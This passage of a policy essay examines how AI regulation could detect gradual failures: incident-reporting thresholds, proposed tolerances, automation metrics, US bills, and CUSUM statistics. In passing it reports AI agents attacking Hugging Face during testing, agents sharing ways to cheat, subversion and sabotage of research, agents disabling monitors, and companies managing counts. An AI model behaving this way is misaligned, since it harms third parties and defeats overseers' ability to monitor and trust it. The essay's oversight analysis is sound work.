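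The wording of the trigger matters a great deal in mandatory systems. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim describe. SB 53's phrase "a single incident" could be a similar loophole.

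A low threshold also has drawbacks. Wei and Heim warn that too many reports can overwhelm the people who read them, and that companies afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records. The second danger is especially serious for slow change because a company can avoid reporting a trend by never calculating it, whereas a death is hard to hide that way.

### What AI has and what it lacks

The older industries have agreed categories of failure, a known amount of exposure, and a regulator that can act on what it learns. AI has some of each, but not all three in the same place.

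AI companies are probably best placed to measure exposure, the amount of use by which incidents are divided to get a rate. A device manufacturer divides incidents by patients or devices, a bank by transactions, and a nuclear operator by hours of reactor operation. An AI company that hosts its own models can count conversations, agents' actions and hours of unsupervised work, often in more detail than older industries could. But regulators and the public rarely see these figures, and OpenAI's list of 19 cases left them out. If anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer, even the developer may not know how much people use it.

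A device manufacturer must use international codes when it files a trend report, so a regulator can recognise the same problem in two companies' products. Wei and Heim note that AI has no comparable consensus on how to classify or investigate incidents. If one company counts an agent's false statement as deception and another counts it as a mistake, their deception rates can't be compared. A company could also lower its reported rate by changing its definition. Regulators could begin with behaviour that is easier to recognise, such as an agent switching off a monitor, and leave harder categories until later.

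Article 88 lets a regulator order a manufacturer to fix a worsening trend before anyone has suffered serious harm. SB 53 gives no Californian authority a similar power, whereas the European Commission can already enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

AI also changes faster than most of these products. A manufacturer may sell the same patch for ten years, long enough to learn its normal rate of rashes. Developers replace AI models within months, so by the time a company knows the normal rate of problems for one model, many users will have moved to the next. The company could still run the same tests on every new model and compare the results, but it would have to leave the tests unchanged despite its incentive to improve them.

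Weighing benefits against risks also doesn't transfer easily to AI. The manufacturer of a heart patch can compare the rashes it causes with the heart attacks it prevents. A general-purpose model has no single intended benefit, so its developer could justify almost any increase in minor failures by pointing to everything else the model does. A fixed limit on that increase would be a cruder test, but developers would find it harder to dispute.

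The hardest case is still a change without incidents, as in the hospital where doctors review fewer proposals every year. Wei and Heim distinguish incidents from "issues", which are hazardous conditions that could lead to incidents. They find that reporting systems in nuclear energy and civil aviation appear to accept reports of both. In such a system, a nurse who noticed that doctors were approving proposals without reading them could report this before it harmed a patient.

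The EU's rule for diagnostic tests is another model, because it compares performance with a stated level and doesn't require harm. For the hospital, this would mean measuring how well the doctors and the AI system perform together. If the supplier had stated that doctors using its system would catch at least 80 of 100 planted errors, a fall to 60 would be reportable even if no patient had been harmed that year.

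## What trend-based duties have been proposed for AI?

No AI law would yet require the hospital's supplier to report that doctors using its system had begun to miss more planted errors. In 2026, researchers, a leading AI company and members of Congress proposed duties that would partly fill this gap. Some would only lower the threshold for reporting a single event. Others would track a rate or level over time, but most of these don't specify a limit or what happens once it is passed.

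### Tolerances for continuing harm

Gomez and colleagues come closest to proposing a full trend trigger. Event triggers don't suit standing conditions such as psychological harm from chatbots, so they want companies to report such harm only when there is "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution." The distribution would change, for example, if the number of distressed users stayed the same but more of them were children. The proposal is modeled on bank fraud, which never disappears and which banks escalate only when losses exceed a tolerance.

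The plan has three steps, in a fixed order:

1. Developers and regulators agree on categories of harm.
2. Companies monitor those harms continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies.
3. Someone sets the tolerances. A company must then report a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or the crossing of a fixed limit for one kind of harm.

Companies need common categories before tolerances can be set, because they currently measure different things. OpenAI's figure for distressed users of ChatGPT is a share of users, whereas the study of disempowerment potential in Claude counted conversations. Suppose two companies each have a million weekly users who hold ten conversations each, and 700 users at each company have one worrying conversation. If the first company counts users, it will report 0.07%. If the second counts conversations, it will report 0.007%.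 Only the first would exceed a tolerance of 0.05%, although their users are equally badly off. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks could use tolerances for operational losses only after they had agreed on categories and reported them consistently.

Monitoring has to come before tolerances because a late baseline hides earlier harm. Suppose the true rate of some harm doubles from 0.05% to 0.10% over two years, and a company starts measuring only at the end. If the tolerance is one and a half times the baseline, the company doesn't have to report until the rate reaches 0.15%, three times the original level. If it had measured from the start, it would have had to report at 0.075%, after about a year. Gomez and colleagues warn that if regulators skip the earlier steps, developers will in effect set their own baselines, which nobody will examine.

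Working in this order would be slow. Too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish baselines. Data on conversations are plentiful, but they belong to a few private companies, which would probably have to pool them. Agreeing on categories could take years, while developers replace their models within months. A regulator could shorten the wait by making companies keep samples of raw data now, so that analysts could later calculate a baseline for whichever categories are agreed on. But companies would then store sensitive conversations for longer, which would reduce users' privacy.

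The proposal also concerns harm. A fall in the number of doctors who read an AI system's suggestions is not yet a harm, so the hospital would have nothing to measure under the proposal unless the agreed categories included weakened oversight.

### Grouping small incidents and counting near misses

Gomez and colleagues also propose that assessors group incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual root cause, with a different time window for each type of cause. The capability category makes this broader than the EU's rule for banks, which groups only incidents with the same apparent root cause. For example, thousands of unconnected criminals who commit fraud with the same model would have no common plan or software fault, but they would all rely on the same ability of the model. Grouping by capability could treat their frauds as one large incident, which SB 53 probably doesn't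 allow because it refers to "a single incident". Grouping would be much harder if the criminals used several companies' models, because no company could see the whole pattern.

Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold for individual events, making theft of a model and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. More generally, they would base the trigger on how much the government or the public would learn from a report. An event would qualify if it was unexpected, if it revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or if it exposed a failure of safety or security. Regulators could revise the list, since an event that once seemed alarming may become well understood.

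This test could catch some slow changes, because an unexpected rate can be as informative as an unexpected event. But a company that had predicted a steady rise in deception by its models could say that the rise was no surprise, so the test works better for new problems than for expected ones.

Near-miss reports would help more with problems that grow. In the earlier example of unreviewed actions by AI agents, 1 action in 100,000 caused a reportable harm and the number of actions doubled every month. After four months there was still an 86% chance that no such harm had occurred. If there were 30 near misses for every harm, an authority that received reports of them would expect to have four or five by then. Their number would double every month, giving the authority an early sign of growth. The authority would still need to know how many actions agents were taking to tell that the volume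 had grown and not the danger of each action.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. Such a system would produce the series of numbers that a trend trigger needs, though it would not itself be a trend trigger.

### Periodic reports on unreleased models

Most transparency duties in SB 53 apply when a company releases a model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest users of their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets. They therefore favour periodic reports on unreleased models. They also argue, crediting METR and other evaluators, that fixed reporting dates remove an incentive to rush a safety assessment just before a launch. For urgent incidents, a company could send a brief notice at once and a full report after dealing with the problem.

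The reports would need minimum contents. If a company must report only the risk assessments it chooses to carry out, it can avoid reporting by assessing less, or less carefully. SB 53's existing duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use has this weakness.

Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for looking hard and finding problems. This is sensible for learning about new problems, but combining reports can hide a trend. Suppose five companies each record 20 serious cases of misbehaviour in one quarter. In the next quarter, four of them record 15 each and the fifth records 40. The total is 100 both times, so a regulator that saw only the total would miss that one company's cases had doubled. It would be better to give the regulator each company's figures in confidence and publish only the totals.

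Which officials can read the reports also matters. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict the sharing of assessments of internal use, which may be the best source on risks to national security. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act would allow European authorities to share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. Without such sharing, officials in Sacramento and Brussels could each have only part of the evidence of the same gradual change.

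Neither the proposed reports nor their minimum contents include a limit, so a company that reported a worse figure every quarter would still meet its duty in full.

### Measures of how far AI has automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed list of things to measure. Written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain, it proposes 14 measures of how much AI research is automated and how well people oversee it. Much of the paper concerns the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap because AI systems produce work faster than people can check it. It could also narrow the gap because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with the checking.

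Five of the measures bear directly on gradual loss of control. Each of them could also change for a less worrying reason.

| Measure | A worrying change | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, split by how closely people reviewed it | Defects rise in work that nobody reviewed | Staff have become better at finding defects |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert real research | More attempts, or more serious ones | Better monitors, or more work done by AI |
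| Share of deliberately planted sabotage that a company's checks catch | The share falls | The testers have designed harder sabotage |
| List of actions that AI systems may take without human approval | The list grows | The systems have become more reliable |
| Computing as a share of research spending | The share rises as AI replaces staff | Chips have become more expensive |

The measures are more useful in combination. Suppose 1% of closely reviewed work contains a serious defect, compared with 6% of unreviewed work. If the unreviewed share grows from 20% to 70%, the overall defect rate rises from 2% to 4.5%, so reviewing less has made the company's work worse. But if the defect rate for unreviewed work were also 1%, the same fall in review would look like sensible delegation. Chan and colleagues give a similar example, in which AI systems take a larger part in high-stakes decisions while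 defects in their work become more common.

The planted-sabotage measure is the research laboratory's version of the hospital's planted-error test. It shows whether the checks would catch a system told to commit sabotage, but not whether a system would do so unprompted.

Companies would collect most of the figures. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with figures on AI's use in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, how computing power is divided among activities, and the share of spending that goes to computing. Independent researchers could estimate a few figures, such as the number of researchers a company employs, from public sources.

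Chan and colleagues recommend no limit for any of these measures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes the difficulty of deciding what value would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish similar figures, and OpenAI's include how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. But according to the paper, neither company has proposed a level at which it would restrict its activities. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for the speed of AI progress, but that speed could stay constant while staff understood less and less of the work behind it.

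The same paper objects that none of the companies' published measures covers how well staff understand their work. This omission matters because reviewers can approve a program just as easily after they stop understanding it. The paper also mentions a proposal by Lifland and others to require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. The delay would slow the cycle without anyone having to measure it, but it would also slow safety research.

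### Monitoring by outsiders

The duties described so far all depend on companies that may not want to find a problem. Outsiders can look for problems without relying on those companies, and can compare several of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and has published a report on trends in the results. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tracks loss-of-control incidents. Public databases collect AI incidents of all kinds.

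These projects support different conclusions. If an institute gives the same test to each new model, a rising score doesn't depend on how many people use the models or how many journalists write about them. But a score measures what a model can do, and the hospital's doctors could stop checking a model even if its scores never changed. A count of incidents better reflects what happens in practice, but it has to be divided by the amount of use. If reported incidents rise fivefold while use of AI agents rises fourfold, incidents per use rise by only 25%.

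The way a database collects cases can also create an apparent trend. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's monitor relies on reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and encourages contributors with a leaderboard. A few enthusiastic contributors could make a month with few incidents look dangerous. Even so, outside reports reveal problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

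Outside monitoring would complement a duty on companies but could not replace it. Outsiders can't count incidents that leave no public trace, and if they find a worsening trend, the only certain consequence is publicity.

### Changes to California's law

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

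The word "could" would remove the requirement of harm. The duty to monitor may be even more useful, because OpenAI discovered several of its 2026 cases only months after they happened. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal probably would too.

But the definition is narrow. It would exclude the message board on which OpenAI's agents helped each other cheat, because at first no third party was involved. It would also exclude the roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki, unless the agents had obtained confidential information there. OpenAI's proposal would therefore have covered the attack in July but not the build-up in May and June. It lowers the event threshold for one kind of incident and wouldn't require anyone to report a rate.

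The Carnegie Endowment's November report is less specific about the trigger. Singer and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they count sorting that information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk. Their call for a response to AI that automates AI research is a reason to watch the trend toward automation, since a long period of partial automation would presumably come before full automation, but it isn't yet a reporting rule.

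### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version of the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act in July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). It required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That version grew out of a broader draft that would also have required developers to report safety incidents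 to federal and state regulators (Trahan's office, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Because each model is checked individually, the process would catch a gradual change only if evaluators compared the new model with earlier ones. It would also do little if users slowly stopped supervising a model after its release.

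The SAFE AI Act is the most far-reaching proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November that includes incident reporting, safety frameworks and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a release from Jacobs's office. The later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them.

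It would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, two powers that apply directly to gradual change. CAISI could make companies specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the resources they put into developing frontier models, and could make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

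Suppose a company specifies that the length of the tasks its models can complete will at most double every six months. If its January model handles 16-hour tasks, its July model may handle tasks of up to 32 hours. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check but less exact. If a company doubles its computing power in a year, as its limit allows, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result, its effective computing power quadruples.

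This would set a tolerance with consequences for exceeding it, which most of the other proposals lack. But the draft allows CAISI to impose such bounds without requiring it to. Companies would specify the bounds, so their effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject generous ones. A required level of oversight would also need a test, because a person could easily satisfy a rule requiring human approval of every change to a program by approving everything unread.

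Most of the draft would also take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, which is unlikely, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. METR estimated Anthropic's rate of progress for October 2026 at about twice its earlier rate. At that pace, Anthropic would advance as far in 18 months as it once did in three years.

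The table separates proposals that watch a trend from those that respond to individual events or models.

| Proposal | Does it watch a trend? | Who measures? | What happens past the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerances for continuing harms | Yes | Developers | The developer reports |
| Grouping incidents by root cause | No, it adds incidents together | Developers or an authority | The group counts as one incident |
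| Near-miss reports | No, but they supply data for a trend | Developers | The developer reports each event |
| Periodic reports on unreleased models | Only if they repeat the same figures | Developers | They set no limit |
| GovAI's measures of automation | Yes | Developers, governments and researchers | They set no limit |
| Outside monitoring | Yes | Institutes and databases | Publicity |
| OpenAI's changes to SB 53 | No | Developers | The incident comes under the law |
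| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | No | Independent organisations | The government can block a model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, if CAISI uses its powers | Government evaluators and developers | The company breaks a binding rule |

### Which gradual failures would remain?

The proposals are best suited to addressing AI's growing role in its own development. GovAI's metrics would show how fast that role is growing, and the SAFE AI draft could restrict it. Nobody has yet proposed which metric should trigger which restriction.

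Defect rates and lists of permitted actions would show a fall in human review inside AI companies, but a fall elsewhere would mostly go unseen. The hospital isn't a frontier developer, and its supplier may not be one either. The developer of the underlying model could count how often customers switch on automatic approval, but none of these proposals clearly requires it to.

A count of subversion attempts would measure the spread of cheating among agents fairly directly, and grouping cheats by root cause would stop a company from dismissing each one as trivial. Both would work less well if the cheating passed between agents from different companies, since each company would see only its own share. Near-miss reports to a common authority would help in that case, provided companies described the behaviour in the same terms.

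Tolerances suit the problem of users handing over their judgement to AI, because researchers can already estimate the rate of worrying conversations. But a tolerance based on change would allow a high rate as long as it stayed steady. The fixed limits in the plan by Gomez and colleagues could prevent this if regulators were willing to say how much of this harm is too much.

None of the proposals would detect a decline in institutions' need for people. They mostly measure what happens at AI developers, while the decline would happen at employers, hospitals and government departments. Extending the same duties to every organisation that uses AI would not be enough, because the overall need for people can fall even if no individual organisation's need does.

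Suppose the doctors in one hospital group review 60% of an AI system's proposals, and those in a cheaper group review 10%. The first group treats 80% of patients initially, so doctors review half of all proposals. Price competition then cuts that group's share of patients to 30%, and doctors review a quarter of all proposals. Neither group has changed its practice, so a trend trigger applied to each group separately would never fire. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to weaken human influence.

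Only a body that collected figures from the whole sector could see the fall. GovAI's industry-wide totals follow that principle, but they cover only AI research. A national statistics office is the natural body to collect figures for the wider economy, and the government would have to be the one with a duty to respond, since no company is responsible for the total. Britain already has a duty of this kind for inflation, which applies without anyone having to identify which businesses changed their prices. When inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do.

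## How would a statistical trend trigger work, and when would it fail?

The Bank of England's letter-writing rule is easy to apply because Britain has an official measure of inflation and a fixed target. A trend trigger for AI would usually have to rely on counts of small failures, which vary by chance. If a system normally produces 20 minor reports a week, chance alone typically moves the count by four or five in either direction, so a single week with 27 reports is only weak evidence of a change, though several such weeks in a row are much stronger evidence. In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians worked out how to add up weak evidence of this kind, and factories and hospitals have long used their methods.

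### The sequential test and the cumulative sum chart

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the data while they are still arriving. Either the rate is at its normal level, λ₀, or it has risen to a higher level, λ₁. Each new count x gets a score:

ℓ(x) = ln [ P(x if the rate is λ₁) / P(x if the rate is λ₀) ]

The score is positive if the higher rate fits the count better and negative if the normal rate does. The analyst adds up the scores and stops when the total either rises to ln((1 − β)/α), concluding that the rate has risen, or falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), concluding that it is normal. Here α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β is the acceptable chance of missing a real rise.

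Counts of independent events usually follow a Poisson distribution, for which the score simplifies to:

ℓ(x) = x · ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

For a rise from 20 to 30 reports a week, a week's score is about 0.405x − 10, where x is the number of reports that week. If α and β are both 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94. Three weeks with 27, 26 and 29 reports score 0.95, 0.54 and 1.76. The total of 3.25 is above the upper limit, so the test signals a rise in the third week, although no week reached 30 reports. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a version of the test to the records of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients, and showed that it could have raised suspicion well before his arrest.

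Wald's test is less suitable for monitoring that never ends, because it stops once it reaches a decision. Removing the lower limit doesn't solve the problem, because the total then keeps falling during normal weeks, which delays detection of a later rise. A normal week subtracts 1.89 from the total on average, and a week at the higher rate adds 2.16. After a year of normal weeks, the rate could stay at 30 for about 45 weeks before the total got back to zero.

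The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, removes this credit by never letting the total fall below zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)). For Poisson counts, dividing by ln(λ₁/λ₀) turns it into something an official could calculate by hand:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), where k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

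Each week the official adds the new count to a running total, S, subtracts the reference value k, and sets S to zero if the result is negative. The alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen level, h.

### False alarms against delay

A lower alarm level detects a rise sooner but produces more false alarms. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, the average of a series shifted at observation 500 by a tenth of its usual random variation, far too little to see by eye. A CUSUM with an alarm level of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. A level of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

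Their survey also gives a formula for the trade. If the authority will accept one false alarm every A weeks on average, the delay after a sudden change is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(A) / D

D is the average score per week after the change. Because A appears inside a logarithm, making false alarms much rarer adds only a little delay. The size of the change matters far more. With A at 438 weeks, a jump from 20 reports to 30 takes about three weeks to detect, but a jump from 20 to 22 takes about 63 weeks, even on a chart designed to detect it. If the same system had ten times as many users, and so ten times as many reports, the same 10% increase would take about six weeks to detect. This is a good reason to pool data across companies, at least where they count the same thing.

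In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden proved that the CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible for any method with the same rate of false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, recounts the proof.

The choice of test affects both how soon a trigger detects a trend and how likely it is to raise a false alarm. St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplants in 2000 over concern about deaths. In *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (2004), Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues ran seven tests on all 371 operations since 1986, mostly against a benchmark of 15% of patients dying within 30 days. Wald's test signalled a high death rate at operation 56 and the CUSUM at operation 57, both in 1990. A simpler rule, triggered by eight deaths in any ten consecutive operations, did not signal until operation 230, in 1994. But that rule had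 a 0.2% chance of a false alarm over the whole series, compared with 5% for Wald's test and 11% for the CUSUM.

### A rate that grows by 2% a week

Suppose an AI system has a million sessions a week and people file 20 minor reports per million sessions, a rate that grows by 2% every week. A regulator sets a CUSUM to detect a rise from 20 to 30, which gives a reference value of 24.7, and chooses an alarm level of 15. A simpler alarm sounds when a week's rate is at least 50% above the average of the previous eight weeks. The table uses expected values, without random variation.

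| Week | Reports per million sessions | CUSUM | Excess over the previous eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.4 | 0 | 9% |
| 12 | 25.4 | 0.8 | 9% |
| 14 | 26.4 | 3.7 | 9% |
| 16 | 27.5 | 8.7 | 9% |
| 18 | 28.6 | 15.8 (alarm) | 9% |
| 35 | 40.0 | alarm since week 18 | 9% |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 18, about four months before the rate doubles. Real counts would scatter around this path, so the alarm could come several weeks earlier or later. The regulator could choose a different alarm level, h. The average time between false alarms is at least 1.5ʰ weeks.

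| Alarm level h | Alarm on the expected path | Average time between false alarms, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Week 15 | 8 weeks |
| 10 | Week 17 | 58 weeks |
| 15 | Week 18 | 438 weeks |
| 20 | Week 19 | 3,325 weeks |

The eight-week alarm never goes off on the expected path. Its baseline also grows by 2% a week, so the rate stays about 9% above it, even after a year, when the rate has risen 2.8-fold. The rate would have to grow by more than about 10% a week, doubling in roughly seven weeks, to exceed the baseline by the 50% limit. Lowering the limit to 9% wouldn't help, because random variation would then set off the alarm in about a third of normal weeks.

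A baseline that moves with the data hides slow change. Averaging the new data is harmless and often useful, as long as the analyst compares the average with a fixed baseline. The EU's trend reports for medical devices already work this way.

AI companies could easily create a moving baseline without intending to. Suppose a company releases a new model every 12 weeks and restarts the chart each time, using the latest rate as the new baseline. The CUSUM barely rises above zero before each restart, so on the expected path it still hasn't raised an alarm after the rate has doubled twice. A regulator could prevent this by requiring one baseline per product, which would carry over to each new model unless the regulator approved a change.

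### Finding harm in complaints

Both charts need a rate, which requires a count of all cases or at least of a stable share of them. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) study how an authority that has only complaints, sent one at a time by people who choose to report, can find groups that a system harms more than others.

The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. If young men are 10% of users but file 25% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The test keeps a running score for each group, much as Wald's test does, and flags the group once there is enough evidence that its over-representation exceeds a chosen factor.

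A group might be over-represented in the reports only because its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that a group's ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average. A group over-represented by a factor of c then suffers harm at no less than c/b times the average rate. For example, if no group over-reports by more than 25%, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.75 has a true risk at least 1.4 times the average. The value of b has to come from outside the database, because the database has no record of people who were harmed but didn't report it. The method also assumes that the authority knows each group's share of users and, in its basic form, that reports arrive independently.

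The vaccine test used real reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination, taken from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. Dai and colleagues replayed the reports in order and checked whether any of 29 groups, defined by age and sex, was over-represented by more than a factor of two. The version they found most practical flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas officials in early 2021 would first have needed a reason to single it out.

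No database of mortgage complaints existed, so the researchers simulated one from 2019 data on 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders. They counted it as harm when an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio was refused a loan. They checked 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, and varied which rejected applicants were most likely to complain. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings of the reports.

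| Who complains most | Reports needed at a factor of 1.2 | True risk of the flagged group | Reports needed at a factor of 1.8 | True risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times average | 16,425 | 1.98 times average |
| Everyone rejected, equally | 519 | 1.65 times average | 9,977 | 1.89 times average |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 times average | 4,629 | 1.76 times average |

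At the lower factor, 1.2, a few hundred complaints were enough to find a group with a substantially higher risk, even when many complaints came from people who hadn't suffered the harm. Raising the factor to 1.8, to be more cautious about reporting habits, multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26, and one run still hadn't flagged any group after 40,000. A faster version of the test was less accurate. Set at 1.6, it on average flagged groups whose true risk was only 1.05 times the average when the least creditworthy applicants complained most.

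Because the method compares shares, it isn't misled if publicity makes everyone twice as likely to complain, but it also can't detect a gradual failure that doubles a harm for everyone. An authority could partly get around this by grouping reports by model version instead of demographics, much as Dai and colleagues suggest grouping reports about a medicine by production batch. If a new version accounts for 30% of sessions but 60% of complaints, something has probably become worse.

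### Baselines, reporting habits and growing use

Nobody has agreed on what rate of AI failures is normal. Hospitals have had the same difficulty with much simpler data. Poloniecki and colleagues found figures for Britain's national death rate after heart transplants that ranged from 9% to 12.3%. The best reply is that a provisional baseline is enough to detect change. According to *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023), analysts ordinarily estimate normal behaviour from past data, then monitor new data against that estimate.

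However, a baseline drawn from past results can't show that those results were acceptable. At St George's, a chart with limits based on the hospital's own record detected only an early fall in deaths, although 21% of patients had died over the whole series. A trend trigger therefore also needs a fixed limit of the kind Gomez and colleagues propose, which statistics can't supply.

Changes in reporting habits are harder to deal with. Suppose a system causes 200 minor harms per million sessions and users report 10% of them. If a news story raises that share to 15%, reports rise from 20 to 30 and the CUSUM raises an alarm, although the system hasn't changed. If users get used to the failures and report only 5%, harms can double to 400 while reports stay at 20, and the CUSUM misses the increase. A miss like this is more likely when the change is slow, since people tend to complain about what is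 new. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care left some incidents unreported and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with ChatGPT that people reported online. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, about a week after users began to post examples. The examples were often funny or shocking, so they spread quickly. The second problem developed more slowly. Reddit posts described people who had developed delusions while using ChatGPT, in some cases over several weeks, but these posts led to no comparable response.

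Officials can rely less on voluntary reports by looking for harm themselves. US vaccine monitoring combines VAERS with active surveillance of electronic health records and reviews of individual cases (Undark, 2025). For AI, an auditor could classify a fixed sample of conversations every month, whether or not anyone had complained. This works well for fairly common problems. But if a problem occurs in 20 of every million sessions, a random sample of 10,000 would contain at least one case only about a fifth of the time. For problems that rare, user reports remain useful as a first signal, which the company then has to investigate.

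Growth in use is simpler to correct for, because the regulator can divide the number of failures by the amount of use, but it has to choose the right unit of use. An AI agent that works for an hour has far more opportunity to do damage than one that works for a minute, but each may count as one session. If the typical session becomes twice as long, failures per session could double while failures per hour stay constant. Dividing can also hide a growing total. If the rate halves while use triples, total harm rises by 50%. A society that is becoming dependent on AI has reason to care about the total, so a regulator should watch both the total and the rate.

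The mix of tasks also changes. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) deals with a similar problem, which is that some surgeons operate on sicker patients. Its chart scores each death according to the patient's risk before the operation, so the death of a low-risk patient counts for more. An AI company could adjust for the difficulty of tasks in the same way. But it shouldn't adjust for every change in the tasks, because the regulator may want to know that people are giving AI systems riskier work.

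### Many charts and managed numbers

If a regulator watches 100 measures and each chart gives one false alarm every 438 weeks, the regulator can expect about one false alarm every four weeks in total. In the example of a rate that grows by 2% a week, raising the alarm level from 15 to 26.4 would bring false alarms across all 100 charts back to one every 438 weeks, and would delay the alarm for the real change from week 18 to week 21. In Dai and colleagues' vaccine data, correcting for 29 groups also delayed detection only slightly.

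*Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) suggests a chart that keeps running after an alarm, with an upper limit on its value, whereas an ordinary chart resets to zero. In the paper's example, a fault lasts from time 20 to time 60. The ordinary chart raises four separate alarms, while the new one signals continuously from time 33 to time 66. An official monitoring 100 of the new charts could see which problems were still going on.

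Companies may also lower the count without fixing the problem, for example by making the reporting button harder to find or classifying a borderline case as a user error. This is Christiano's problem of measurable stand-ins again, and no formula prevents it, since the CUSUM is calculated from whatever counts are reported.

An independent auditor could test a company's counting by secretly submitting 100 known failures through its ordinary channels each quarter. If the company counted 90 of them in January and 60 in December, its reported failure rate would have fallen by a third even if the system hadn't improved. The auditor could then correct the series or reject it. The test would also detect undercounting caused by less attentive staff, so a company wouldn't have to be suspected of cheating to take part.

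The test also has to be chosen in advance. Poloniecki and colleagues warn that nobody can calculate the chance of a false alarm if someone decides to test, or chooses the test, after seeing poor results. This applies both to a company that picks a reassuring chart and to a critic who picks an alarming one. A law could require companies to register the measure, baseline, alarm level and unit of use before monitoring starts, and to run the old and new definitions side by side for a while whenever they change a definition.

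### Alarms that nobody has to act on

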